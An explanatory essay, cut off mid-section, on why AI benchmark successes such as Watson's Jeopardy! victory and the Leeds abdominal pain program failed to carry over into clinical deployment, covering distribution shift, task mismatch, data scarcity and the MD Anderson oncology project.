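# When headline benchmark victories fail to carry over into high-stakes deployment

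## What does it mean for a benchmark victory to carry over into use?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) measure their systems with benchmarks, which let people compare systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 500 medical exam questions with an answer key. A game or a contest can serve the same purpose. A result becomes a headline victory when a company or the press publicises it as a sign of general ability. For example, IBM's question-answering system Watson won a headline victory in 2011 by beating two of the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

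A benchmark victory carries over into use when the system performs as well in deployment as the benchmark result suggested it would. A system is deployed when its intended users use it on real cases, such as when a doctor consults a diagnostic program about a patient. A use is high-stakes if an error can harm someone's health or safety, take away their liberty, or lose large sums of money. Diagnosing abdominal pain is high-stakes because a missed case of appendicitis can lead to a burst appendix.

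Two common reasons a benchmark victory fails to carry over are low construct validity and distribution shift. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) gives the example of an "intelligence" benchmark. A model that scores well on it is in some sense intelligent if the benchmark's construct validity is high, but the score may mean nothing if it is low. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was built or tested on and those it is used for, such as when a program built on surgical patients is moved to an emergency department where few people need surgery.

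The 2026 International AI Safety Report, the work of more than a hundred experts, concluded that today's evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* on the OECD's AI policy site.

### From a score to a benefit

Anyone who buys a product because it won a benchmark is making five inferences, usually without spelling them out:

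1. The score reflects the ability named.
2. The ability holds on the users' own cases.
3. The system's output reaches the user intact and in time.
4. The user decides better because of it.
5. Outcomes improve, at a price someone will pay.

Each of the five steps depends on the ones before it, so modest doubts add up. If every step had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, all five would hold about a third of the time.

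A benchmark's scores can be reproducible and still fail to reflect the ability it is meant to measure. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a coding benchmark whose items come from a popular programming tutorial site. The top models are those whose training data included that site, so the benchmark measures memory for particular solutions. Repeating the test would not expose this, because the scores would barely change.

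Such weaknesses are common. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles presenting benchmarks for large language models. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, they found that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, and that 27% of the benchmarks included tasks chosen for convenience. Methods for checking construct validity exist, but *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards agency, describes consistent practice as being at an early stage.

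The remaining four inferences are about hospitals, offices and roads, and a benchmark score is little evidence for any of them. An old medical program illustrates them unusually well because doctors and statisticians tracked it for three decades.

### The Leeds abdominal pain system

In the early 1970s the surgeon Tim de Dombal and colleagues at the University of Leeds built a program to help diagnose acute abdominal pain. Surgeons treating this pain can operate unnecessarily or wait too long. *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) reports that surgeons find nothing wrong in around 25% of operations, while delay can leave 20% of patients with a perforated appendix. About half of the patients who reach hospital have no identifiable serious cause for their pain.

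The doctor filled in a form with 36 items, among them age, sex, where the pain began, temperature and tenderness. The program then applied Bayes' rule to a short list of diseases:

P(disease | findings) ∝ P(disease) × P(finding 1 | disease) × P(finding 2 | disease) × …

The first factor is how common the disease is among the patients who arrive. Each later factor is how often people with that disease show a particular finding. Multiplying the factors assumes that the findings are independent of one another among people with the same disease. This is a simplification, which is why statisticians call the method "naïve" Bayes. The output was a list of possible diagnoses with their probabilities.

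In 1971, de Dombal's team tested the program on 304 patients as they arrived at the team's own hospital, and published the results in 1972. Liu and colleagues report that its sensitivity for appendicitis (the share of true cases it identified) was 98.8%, against 87.4% for unaided doctors, and its specificity (the share of other patients it correctly cleared) was 95.9%, against 85.1%. *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017), an IBM paper on a medical offshoot of Watson, rates the program only as comparable to the hospital's experienced clinicians. Either way, the score was a trustworthy measure of the ability it was meant to measure, because the test cases were real patients with the complaint the program was built for, and surgery usually settled the correct diagnosis.

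Lally and colleagues write that the system did not adapt successfully to other hospitals or regions. In a trial published by J. Wellwood and colleagues in 1992, the system's sensitivity was 63.1%, compared with 79.2% for unaided doctors, though its specificity was slightly better. Across the studies Liu and colleagues collected, its sensitivity ranged from 53% to 99%.

*Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, a 1999 commentary by Hasman, gives two reasons, each corresponding to a part of the formula. Hospitals differ in which patients family doctors refer to them, which changes how common each disease is. Clinicians in different places also understood the same terms differently, which changes how often a finding appears with a disease, and Hasman thought this could make the program dangerous. The Leeds team had anticipated this problem among its own clinicians and dropped items that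 they interpreted differently. Hasman adds that the program could work elsewhere, but only after much extra effort, such as training the staff.

The share of patients who have appendicitis strongly affects how often the program's appendicitis diagnoses are right. In the 1971 Leeds test, 28% of patients had appendicitis, and with the sensitivity and specificity above, about 90% of those diagnoses would be right. At a hospital where 6% have appendicitis, as in the 1992 trial, only about 61% would be right if nothing else changed. The program actually diagnosed appendicitis 180 times in that trial and was right 82 times (46%), so something besides the patient mix had changed. Liu and colleagues found no evidence that the accuracy of such tools varied with how common appendicitis was. The loss of sensitivity is more likely due to differences in who examined the patients. The first Leeds study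 used findings from registrars, who are fairly senior, while later studies relied on more junior doctors.

Filling in the form and running the program took from a few minutes to 20, and Liu and colleagues report that the result frequently came too late. In the 1992 trial, doctors who had the computer used it in half of the eligible cases, and its output was ready before they made their diagnosis in 39%. At another hospital, use fell from 64% of cases to 10% as interest waned. Even the desktop version needed five minutes per patient. For a doctor seeing 15 to 20 patients a day, that adds up to well over an hour, which Hasman considered far too long.

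**Better decisions.** The evidence here is more favourable, but harder to interpret. It seems that doctors' diagnoses can improve after a program arrives even when the program's own accuracy is mediocre. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan, de Dombal and colleagues, 1986) reported on eight hospitals and 16,737 patients. The program's leading diagnosis matched the final one in only 68.2% of the cases it handled, far below the Leeds result, yet the accuracy of doctors' first diagnoses rose from 45.6% before the system arrived to 65.3% afterwards.

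Researchers disagree about what produced the benefit. Doctors who received only the structured paper form went from 45.7% to 56.7%, and those with both the form and the computer reached 64.8%. Adams and colleagues concluded that the form and the computer contributed about equally. A later reanalysis of the same study, cited by Liu and colleagues, split a 27% improvement after six months into 14% from the form, 13% from monthly feedback on the doctors' performance and 1% from the computer's advice. The form worked as a checklist that made tired junior doctors ask every question and write down a diagnosis.

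The 1992 trial points the same way, but its support is weaker than it looks. Doctors admitted 42.8% of patients to hospital without any aid, 38.2% with the form, and 38.5% with both form and computer. Liu and colleagues treat the study as a randomised trial, one that assigns people by chance to use a system or not, but its comparison with unaided doctors appears to be one of before and after, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed to the difference. The trial's unaided group had 689 admissions among 1,610 patients, and Adams and colleagues list 689 among 1,611 at Whipps Cross Hospital in London *before* the computer was installed. The totals for the aided groups match exactly, at 1,332 admissions among 3,583 patients, so the two publications appear to describe the same patients. The comparison between form and computer was made within the later period and does not have this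 before-and-after problem.

A doctor may also ignore good advice, or never ask for it because they are already sure of their diagnosis. Hasman cites an experiment with a different program, for treating fractures, in which trainee doctors were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses but right less than 60% of the time.

Adams and colleagues found that the share of inflamed appendices that had perforated before removal fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92% of patients, but chance could easily explain the difference. In the Whipps Cross figures, perforations were about half as frequent in each of the three aided groups as in the unaided group, but there were only 46 in total, too few to rule out chance. The group that used only the form did nearly as well as the groups that used the computer.

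Adams and colleagues estimated direct savings of about £5 million a year if the whole National Health Service adopted the system, against a cost of £2,500 per computer plus upkeep and, in some places, a part-time assistant. Liu and colleagues replied that the fair comparison was with the paper form, which they judged likely to be 100 to 900 times more cost-effective. That figure needs caution because it appears to compare the price of one sheet of paper (under 50 pence) with that of one handheld computer (£70 to £450), although one computer can serve many patients and each patient needs a new sheet. Even so, if a form brings most of the gain, a hospital has little reason to pay for the program. According to Hasman, the program was never used on a large scale.

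### Three explanations

The Leeds program passed a test that closely resembled the job, but still lost most of its advantage at other hospitals. Many later systems were tested on tasks much less like their eventual use. Three competing explanations for such disappointments lead to different predictions.

The first possible cause is task mismatch, a difference between the tasks in the test and the tasks in use. For example, a model tested on quiz questions with one agreed answer may be used for a patient who has three illnesses and wants to avoid surgery. If mismatch is the main cause, failures should be most common where the test and the work differ most, and adding more of the same kind of data should not help.

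Another possible explanation is a lack of suitable data. A developer may have too few records resembling the users' cases, or no dependable ground truth (the answers treated as correct when training or scoring a system). De Dombal's group found early on that their program's performance dropped significantly when they replaced frequencies counted from real patients with clinicians' own estimates. If this explanation is right, a system with good local data should succeed even if the contest that made it famous had little to do with the work.

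The third explanation is organisational incentives. Developers, sellers and buyers may gain from a favourable story before anyone has evidence for it. If so, developers' own tests should show better results than outsiders' tests, and warnings should be ignored. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that a review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre listed misaligned incentives as one of nine systemic problems with AI benchmarking.

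The abdominal pain studies partly fit this prediction. Liu and colleagues compared tools by their diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result in patients with the disease divided by the odds in those without it. The ratio was about 3 times higher when developers evaluated their own tool, and about 8 times higher when the test took place where the tool was built rather than at another centre. Lally and colleagues cite a similar pattern in a review of 162 medical decision aids, which were more likely to succeed in trials when their developers evaluated them.

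Bias is only one possible explanation for this. Developers also know how to run their tool, train its users and keep its definitions consistent, and the patients at their home centre resemble the ones it learned from. The abdominal pain studies cannot separate these effects, because a tool's developers also carried out all nine of the prospective studies at its home centre, and Liu and colleagues examined one factor at a time. The explanations also overlap in practice, because whether a company gathers suitable data depends partly on whether it can sell its tool without those data.

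Famous failures alone cannot settle the matter, because they are a selected sample. People write about products that were expensive, heavily advertised and embarrassing, so anyone who studies only those products will find heavy advertising behind every failure and won't learn how often it also came before a success. Successes have to be examined with the same questions, and medicine has some from the same era. DXplain, a diagnostic program available to doctors generally, dates from the 1980s, and Lally and colleagues described it in 2017 as commercially successful and extensively used. It gives physicians a list of possible diagnoses, with descriptions and references, and leaves the decision to them. The Leeds program also printed a list and left the decision to the doctor, so that feature alone cannot explain why DXplain lasted and the Leeds program did not.

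## What did Watson do to win Jeopardy!, and how did medicine differ?

IBM built Watson to win *Jeopardy!* but planned from the start to sell the technology. Its chess computer Deep Blue had beaten world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and a decade later its research division wanted a challenge with similar public appeal and more relevance to customers. In *Building Watson*, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) listed health care among the fields where they thought automatic question answering could help professionals make decisions.

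In *Jeopardy!*, a board holds 30 clues in six categories. The host reads a clue aloud, and the first of three players to press a buzzer gets to answer (by custom in the form of a question, such as "What is Chicago?"). A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the player's score, while a wrong one subtracts it and lets the other players try. Players who don't know the answer can stay silent and lose nothing. On a few special clues, and on the last one, called Final Jeopardy, players bet some of their winnings.

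The question-answering programs of the time were far from good enough to win *Jeopardy!*. IBM had one that ranked in the top five at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a research evaluation of such systems. When the team adapted it for *Jeopardy!* and tested it on 500 old clues, it got 13% right. Even on the 5% of clues where it was most confident, it was right less than half the time. Winning human players typically get to answer 40% to 50% of the clues in a game and are right on 85% to 95% of those.

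### From clue to answer

About 20 researchers spent three years on the replacement, a software system called DeepQA. It relied mainly on ordinary text because the answers were too varied for a database to cover most of them. In a sample of 20,000 clues, the team found 2,500 types of answer, such as a country, a film or a chess manoeuvre, and the 200 most common types covered less than half of the clues. Looking an answer up directly in a database worked for fewer than 2% of clues. Watson had no access to the web during play, so the team loaded DeepQA with encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works in advance.

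One clue that Ferrucci and colleagues use to explain the system is "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974." The answer is Richard Nixon.

DeepQA first analysed the question. It parsed the grammar and looked for the word that the answer would replace, which here is "he". That word often indicates what type of answer to look for. "He" indicates only that the answer is male, but "this liquid" or "this maneuver" would narrow the search more. DeepQA could also split a clue containing several facts and work on the parts separately.

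DeepQA then ran several queries on each of several search engines and extracted possible answers from the results, such as document titles and names in passages. To miss as few correct answers as possible, it collected several hundred candidates, most of them wrong. The correct answer was among the top 250 for about 85% of clues, and the later steps could not recover it for the rest.

A quick filter cut the list to about 100 candidates, and DeepQA then gathered evidence for each. It searched again with the candidate added to the words of the clue, and more than 50 scoring programs rated the results. If the search found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974," a program that counts shared words would give Ford and Nixon nearly the same score, since both names are in the sentence. Another program, which compares the grammar, would find that Nixon received the pardon, which is what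 the clue is about. Other programs checked dates and places. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and the date check eliminated Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

Some of this evidence was indirect. Ferrucci's slides, also titled *Building Watson* (2010), show a clue about the liquid that cushions a cell's nucleus. At first, "plasma" scores 0.7 as a liquid and the correct answer, "cytoplasm", scores only 0.2. DeepQA then raises cytoplasm's score because one passage describes it as a fluid, and the system had learned from large amounts of text that a fluid is usually a liquid.

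DeepQA then combined all these scores into one confidence figure for each candidate. The team ran the system on old clues with known answers, and a machine-learning program calculated how much each score should count. It learned different weights for different classes of clue, because a score that helps with a factual question may be useless for a pun.

The last step was deciding whether to buzz. By default, Watson tried to buzz if its confidence in its best answer was above 50% (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014, *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*). The whole process took two hours per clue on a single processor. IBM cut this to between two and six seconds by spreading the work over 2,880 cores.

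A system with good confidence estimates can be accurate on the questions it attempts even if it would get most questions wrong. Ferrucci and colleagues give the example of a system that can answer only 40% of questions correctly. With perfect confidence estimates, it could attempt half of the questions and get 80% of those right, whereas with uninformative estimates its accuracy would stay at 40% however few it attempted. By 2010 Watson could attempt 70% of the clues in unseen test sets and get about 85% of those right.

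### The match and the buzzer

In February 2011 Watson won a televised two-game match against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, probably the two best human players ever. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600.

Two games are poor evidence of how well a system answers questions, as Ferrucci and colleagues had pointed out before the match. A single large bet can decide the result. The practice games are more informative. Tesauro and colleagues report that in late 2010 Watson won 39 of 55 games against people who had reached at least the semi-finals of the show's annual tournament. Those wins also depended partly on clever betting and choice of clues. In IBM's simulations, Watson won 70% of games with its advanced strategies and 50% with simple rules of thumb, although its ability to answer clues was the same in both.

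The public argument was mostly about the buzzer. A light comes on when the host finishes reading a clue, and anyone who buzzes before then is locked out for half a second. According to IEEE Spectrum, Watson received each clue as a text file when it appeared on the screen, and an electronic signal when the light came on. An early version also buzzed electronically. IBM decided that this was too unfair and gave Watson a mechanical "hand" to press a real button, one of its staff told The New Republic. Experienced players could still sometimes beat Watson by anticipating the end of the clue.

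Jennings called the games "scrupulously fair", Computerwoche reported, but wrote that Watson was not yet good enough to beat top players without its buzzer advantage. He told NPR (2011) that if all three players had written their answers on paper, a good human would have beaten Watson nearly every time. Ferrucci agreed that Watson was faster to the buzzer.

IBM's own figures suggest that Jennings was right. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that when Watson and two players of this calibre all tried to buzz, Watson would get in first about 70% of the time, compared with a third if all three had equal reflexes. They also estimated that the ten best players in the show's records tried to answer 85.5% of clues and were right on 91.5% of those, or 78% of all clues. The equivalent for Watson was about 60% using the figures from 2010, but it had improved by the time of the match, so the real gap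 was probably smaller. Speed alone would not have been enough, since a fast player who is usually wrong loses money. Watson won through a real advance in question answering as well as fast reflexes and good betting, but a hospital could use only the question answering.

Watson's most famous mistake came in Final Jeopardy of the first game, where it had to respond. The category was US Cities and the correct response was Chicago, but Watson wrote "What is Toronto?????". IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion* explains that the five question marks indicated a substantial lack of confidence. With so little confidence, Watson probably wouldn't have buzzed in on an ordinary clue.

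### Why the game suited the method

Most *Jeopardy!* clues are factoid questions. Lally and colleagues, the IBM team behind the medical system WatsonPaths, explain that some document usually states both the answer to such a question and the evidence for it outright. The hard part is finding the document and picking out the right words. When the team tried its older system on the 500 clues, the text it searched contained the answers to more than 90% of them. IBM and the show's producers also agreed to leave out two kinds of clue that Watson could not handle, those with pictures or sound and those the host has to explain.

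Jeopardy! had been on the air since 1984, so the team had tens of thousands of old clues with known answers. This let them run more than 5,500 experiments in three years and learn quickly whether each change had helped. The clues in the match also came from the same show as the ones Watson had trained on, so there was little distribution shift.

DeepQA could do more than play *Jeopardy!*, though. In 2008 the team tried it on the TREC questions, which have a simpler form. Without changes it got about 35% right, compared with more than 50% on *Jeopardy!* clues. After the team spent a few weeks adding components made for TREC and retrained the final ranking on TREC questions, accuracy rose above 60%. When they repeated the experiment with a better version in 2010, accuracy rose from 51% to 67%, nearly as good as its performance on *Jeopardy!*. This is only one example, and both sets consist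 of factual questions, but it shows that the method could adapt to new material if someone supplied questions with known answers.

IBM's medical staff knew about that condition. In a 2012 presentation called *Clinical Decision Support*, Martin Kohn, a physician at IBM Research, listed the constraints that came from building Watson for the game. They included content that didn't change, a single questioner at a time and the need for a history of questions and answers to train on.

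### From medical trivia to patient cases

IBM first tested Watson in medicine on Doctor's Dilemma, a Jeopardy!-like quiz competition for trainee doctors run by the American College of Physicians. A typical clue is "Skin rash associated with Lyme disease". The team gave Watson medical textbooks and guidelines, trained it on 5,000 of the competition's questions and tested it on 188 new ones. Watson's top ten answers included the correct one for 77% of the questions, up from 49% before the adaptation. Ferrucci and other colleagues published the results in *Watson: Beyond Jeopardy!* (2013), and William Hersh, a professor of medical informatics, reviewed them in *Chapter Nine*, a post on The Health Care Blog.

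Hersh was unimpressed by the study's design. It did not compare Watson with other search tools, and when he typed its three sample questions into Google, the top result contained the answer each time. Readers could not see the 188 test questions. The team also had not tested whether Watson told doctors anything new or changed their decisions. The study was also limited because, although the subject had changed from general knowledge to medicine, the task was still to match a short description to a name. As with TREC, the improvement shows that Watson could learn a new subject, but provides little evidence about whether it could do a different job.

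Diagnosing a patient is a different task. Lally and colleagues give the example of a 32-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes whose kidneys are gradually failing. Her haemoglobin is low and her red blood cells look normal. The low haemoglobin means that she has anaemia, and the normal cells narrow down which type. Kidneys make the hormone erythropoietin, and a lack of it causes that type of anaemia, so this is the most likely problem. Each of these facts is in a textbook, but probably no document puts them together for this patient.

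When IBM asked medical experts how they solved such cases, many drew a diagram with arrows from the symptoms to possible causes and on to a conclusion. WatsonPaths builds a similar diagram. It extracts the relevant findings from the description, then sends Watson short factual questions about them, such as which disease causes both a tremor at rest and difficulty walking. Watson's answers become new points in the diagram, and its confidence in each answer becomes the strength of the link. WatsonPaths also works backwards from the possible answers. If one option is a particular part of the brain, it searches for diseases that affect that part and checks whether any match what it found from the symptoms.

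It then combines the links. Suppose that the tremor points to Parkinson's disease with strength 0.8 and the difficulty walking does so with strength 0.4. If the two clues are independent, the probability that at least one of them is right is:

1 − (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.88

If Parkinson's disease then points to an answer option with strength 0.9, that option gets 0.88 × 0.9, or about 0.79. Assuming independence is a simplification, as it was in the Leeds program. Lally and colleagues note that fever is common in Lyme disease, but a patient with a fever probably doesn't have Lyme disease, because so many other things cause fevers. They were working on a version that reasoned from causes to effects, but it had not measurably improved accuracy.

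They tested WatsonPaths on 500 new multiple-choice questions from commercial study materials for medical exams. For comparison, they also tested Watson, adapted to medicine, and a simple search program that counted how often each option appeared in relevant passages. Guessing would get about 19.8% right. Independent annotators classified 156 questions as asking for a diagnosis. The rest asked for things like the best treatment or the organism responsible for an infection. Scores on these remaining questions can be calculated from the other two columns.

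| System | All 500 questions | 156 diagnosis questions | Other 344 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple search | 30.6% | 41.0% | 25.9% |
| Watson adapted to medicine | 42.0% | 53.8% | 36.6% |
| WatsonPaths | 48.0% | 64.1% | 40.7% |

Watson, which had beaten the best Jeopardy! players in the world, got fewer than half of these questions right, even though the correct answer was among the choices. It still clearly outperformed simple search. WatsonPaths, which broke the cases into steps, improved on Watson by 6 percentage points overall, with gains of about 10 points on diagnosis questions and only about 4 on the others. Most of the others required a diagnosis first and then a further step, so there was more that could go wrong.

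According to Lally and colleagues, Watson did well when one phrase in the question was strongly associated with the right diagnosis. WatsonPaths did better when another detail ruled out the obvious diagnosis, or when the obvious diagnosis didn't explain a second symptom. It also handled irrelevant details better. These could mislead Watson, which treated all the text as potentially important. This matters outside exams because medical records are full of irrelevant details.

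These results are good evidence of task mismatch. Watson was designed to find an answer that someone had written down, and it struggled when it had to work one out. Changing its method helped, as we would expect from a mismatch. The evidence isn't conclusive, because exam cases may simply be harder than quiz clues, and the study had no human test-takers for comparison. Lally and colleagues themselves expected the largest further gains to come from improving Watson's answers to the short factual questions. Large language models have since scored far higher on medical exams.

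A lack of data was also part of the problem. The team had only 1,000 exam questions to train on, and few dependable answers to the smaller questions that WatsonPaths generates along the way. They used 1,039 Doctor's Dilemma questions instead, knowing that these were a poor fit because a quiz question has one correct answer, while a question like "What causes hypertension?" has many. Data was scarce partly because nobody had a reason to write down the answer to every small step in a doctor's reasoning, whereas a game show produces thousands of questions with agreed answers every year.

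Treating real patients is even less like *Jeopardy!* than answering exam questions is. The writer of an exam question has already collected the facts and made sure that exactly one option is correct. The test also left out questions that required looking at an image. A doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, and may find that the patient has two illnesses or none. IBM's researchers understood this, and Ferrucci's slides end with a list of changes needed to take Watson beyond *Jeopardy!*, including moving from specific questions to entire medical records and from single answers to a dialogue with the user.

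### The cost of being wrong

Even if Watson had been as accurate on patients as it was on quiz clues, it would have needed a different rule for when to answer. Suppose that a right answer gains G, a wrong answer loses L and silence changes nothing. If c is the probability that the answer is right, answering is worthwhile on average when:

c × G > (1 − c) × L, or equivalently c > L / (G + L)

In *Jeopardy!* a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, so L equals G and the threshold is 50%, the same as Watson's default. If a wrong treatment does nine times as much harm as the right one does good, the threshold rises to 9 / (1 + 9), or 90%. Nine is only an illustration, and the real ratio depends on the illness and the drug.

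An answer with 80% confidence is therefore a good bet in the game but a bad one in this example. Over 100 clues of equal value, a player would get 80 right and 20 wrong, and gain the value of 60 clues. Over 100 patients, the benefit would be 80 units and the harm 20 × 9 = 180, a net harm of 100 units. Popular Science's 2011 article on Watson's move into medicine made a similar point, that 80% confidence is enough to risk money on but leaves a one in five chance that the patient has something else.

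Staying silent in Jeopardy! usually hurts a player's chances because it gives opponents an opportunity to take the money. Tesauro and colleagues calculated that, for an average player early in a game, a correct answer to a $1,000 clue raises the chance of winning by about 3.25 percentage points, while staying silent lowers it by about 0.86. A player should therefore buzz even at 44% confidence. When the researchers explained a 50% threshold to former contestants, some objected strongly that even this seemed too low.

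Doing nothing can harm patients too. If leaving the illness untreated does 1 unit of harm in the example above, the threshold falls from 90% to 80%. But a doctor who doesn't follow the computer's advice can usually order another test or use a treatment they already had in mind. If that option brings half a unit of benefit on average, the threshold rises to 95%.

The obvious way around the problem is to let the doctor decide. Popular Science reported that in medicine Watson would list the possible answers with a probability for each, including the unlikely ones, instead of giving only one. This makes a wrong first choice less dangerous if the doctor has the time and knowledge to notice it. It also makes the probabilities more important. A stated confidence of 90% is useful only if about nine in ten such answers turn out to be right, and checking this requires many cases with known answers.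 IBM had plenty of these for quiz clues, but it needed doctors to supply them for the cancer products it later sold.

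## What did IBM build for cancer care, and where did its knowledge come from?

IBM developed two separate Watson advisers for cancer doctors, both starting around 2012 with a cancer hospital as a partner. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston worked with IBM on the Oncology Expert Advisor, which never reached clinical use. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold to hospitals around the world. The health news site STAT investigated both projects in a September 2017 article, which Scientific American reprinted as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*.

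### The Oncology Expert Advisor

Lynda Chin, who chaired MD Anderson's department of genomic medicine, conceived the center's project and approached IBM after the *Jeopardy!* match. The Medical Republic's *When it comes to medical care, the dreams of artificial intelligence* reports that MD Anderson signed the first contract in June 2012. The contract called for a pilot system that would analyse the center's own data to learn about patients' outcomes, starting with people who had a lower-risk form of myelodysplastic syndrome, a group of blood cancers. IBM was also to learn how such data might be used in a cancer product it was already developing with the health insurer WellPoint.

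Chin wanted to bring specialist advice to patients who would never see a specialist. She said in a Daily Herald article that getting expert care meant travelling to an expert center, and that there were never enough of these centers.

MD Anderson (2013) said the adviser would assemble a patient's history from doctors' notes and test results, compare it with published research and guidelines, and list treatment options, including trials of experimental drugs. Researchers would also use it to compare patients who had responded differently to the same treatment and look for the reasons. Chin stressed that the adviser would not rely only on established treatments, because these would not be enough for many patients.

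Even the first of these steps was difficult. The encyclopedias and news articles that Watson searched for *Jeopardy!* were written for the general public, but doctors write notes for themselves and their colleagues. These notes contain mistakes, shorthand, personal styles and ambiguous acronyms. For example, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate. Chin told STAT that teaching a machine to read a record was much harder than anyone had thought, and that her team spent countless hours on it.

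*Applying Artificial Intelligence to Address the Knowledge Gaps in Cancer Care*, a paper about the project, gives measurements of how well the reading went. The team established the correct answers for about 1,000 patients and scored the program with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision, the share of the program's reported facts that were right, and recall, the share of the facts in the records that it found. F1 was between 90% and 96% for facts that do not depend on time, such as the diagnosis, but 63% to 65% for the timeline of a patient's treatments. If precision and recall were both 64%, the program would miss over a third of the entries in a treatment history, and over a third of the entries it reported would be wrong. That is a serious weakness in cancer care, because the next treatment often depends on which ones have already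 failed.

The program did better on the later steps. It found 99.9% of the approved therapies it should have suggested, though about one in eight of its suggestions was wrong. For clinical trials, it found about 97% of those it should have suggested, and about 97% of its suggestions were correct. The team concluded that such an adviser was technically feasible. But the study used only records of past patients, so it could not show whether doctors would make better decisions with the program.

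CIO, a magazine for technology managers, reports that the project expanded to five more types of leukaemia after eight months and to lung cancer two years later. IBM's Rob Merkel explained the shift to lung cancer by saying the project was in an "evaluation phase", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*.

In 2016 MD Anderson replaced its medical records system, ClinicStation, with Epic, a commercial system. The team had run its leukaemia and lung cancer pilots on ClinicStation and never adapted the adviser to Epic, so the adviser could not receive new patient information. Its data on drugs and clinical trials also needed updating. IBM ended its support for the pilot system on September 1, 2016. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* quotes the agreement then in force, which stated that the system was not ready for clinical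 use and prohibited anyone from using it to treat patients.

The change of records system explains why testing could not resume, but it does not fully explain the failure. By then the project had run for four years without being used routinely at MD Anderson or piloted at any other hospital.

### What the auditors examined

In early 2017, the University of Texas System, which includes MD Anderson, published an audit of the project titled *Special Review of Procurement Procedures*. The audit put the cost at more than $62.1 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*. Ars Technica reports that about $39 million of this went to IBM and nearly $23 million to PwC, a consulting firm hired to write a business plan for the adviser.

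The auditors found that MD Anderson had awarded only one of the project's seven service agreements through a competitive process. They checked ten invoices and found evidence of correct review and approval for two, The Medical Republic reports. For four others, staff remembered verbal approval to pay but had no documents. Some fees were just below the threshold for approval by the university's governing board. MD Anderson also spent donations before receiving them, leaving the project with an $11.59 million deficit.

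The auditors also found that Chin had not put the project through the IT department's approval process. She argued that it was research, not an IT project. The auditors disagreed and thought the department should have overseen the work. It would have been in a good position to help with the move to Epic. Chin replied angrily, accusing the auditors of dismissing her expert opinion without justification. She argued that the IT leaders had accepted her decision, since they never asked her to follow their policies.

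The university's chancellor, William McRaven, acknowledged that MD Anderson had paid contractors whether or not they completed the work originally agreed. He said that the goals of a research project inevitably shift, which is a reasonable defence of changing them. But he also said that the records were too incomplete to determine whether the contractors had met the revised goals, so MD Anderson could not show what it had received for much of its money.

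IBM had a financial reason to want a working product. *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, a critical blog post by Dinsmore, quotes a contract clause under which MD Anderson, once the adviser was fully operational, would have paid IBM about a third of the value it derived from the adviser, and at least $450,000 a month. But IBM and PwC were earning tens of millions of dollars in the meantime, so the prospect of that payment did little to force an early decision about whether the project was working.

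IBM replied, correctly, that the auditors had assessed procurement, not the system's value. The auditors wrote that their report should not be read as an opinion on the system's scientific basis or capabilities, which an outside consultant was reviewing separately. But IBM also cited the audit for a favourable result, saying that Watson had "achieved 90% accuracy in lung cancer decision support". The auditors had only repeated what cancer staff told them, that an internal pilot had reached nearly 90% and that the system needed significant updating before any further tests. The audit is therefore strong evidence of poor management but weak evidence of how good or bad Watson's advice was.

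### Too few patients to learn from

Chin left MD Anderson in 2015, before the project ended. She later described to STAT's reporters a more basic obstacle than messy records or management. Even a program that read records perfectly would need far more patients to discover which treatments work best for whom. MD Anderson had boasted in 2013 of treating more than 100,000 patients a year in Houston. But a hospital might have 10,000 patients with lung cancer, Chin said, and that "is still not a very big number".

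Suppose researchers divide 10,000 patients by four stages of disease, five genetic subtypes and five histories of earlier treatment. This makes 100 groups with an average of 100 patients each. If half of an average group received one drug and half another, each drug would have 50 patients. A side effect that affects 4% of people would appear in about two patients on each drug, far too few to compare the drugs' rates. Real groups would vary in size, and those with rarer combinations would be even smaller. Pooling records from many hospitals would help, but no network of hospitals was supplying them.

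Dinsmore doubts this is why the project failed, since the team knew from the start how many patients MD Anderson had. He also points out that Chin gave the auditors other reasons for the lack of outside pilots, namely that potential partners showed little interest and that security reviews of the cloud database took too long.

These accounts are compatible if they explain different failures. The shortage of patients limited what the adviser could discover, while the lack of partners and the slow reviews kept it from reaching other hospitals. Neither prevented MD Anderson from using a simpler adviser that only read its own patients' records and suggested known treatments. Unreliable treatment histories and the unfinished move to Epic seem more likely to have prevented that. Lack of suitable data was part of the explanation, but the hospital's management made the problem worse.

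### How doctors trained Watson for Oncology

IBM answered Chin's criticisms by stressing that her work was separate from Watson for Oncology, which specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering had validated before hospitals used it. Watson for Oncology also avoided her largest problem, discovering which treatments worked, because doctors specified which ones it should recommend.

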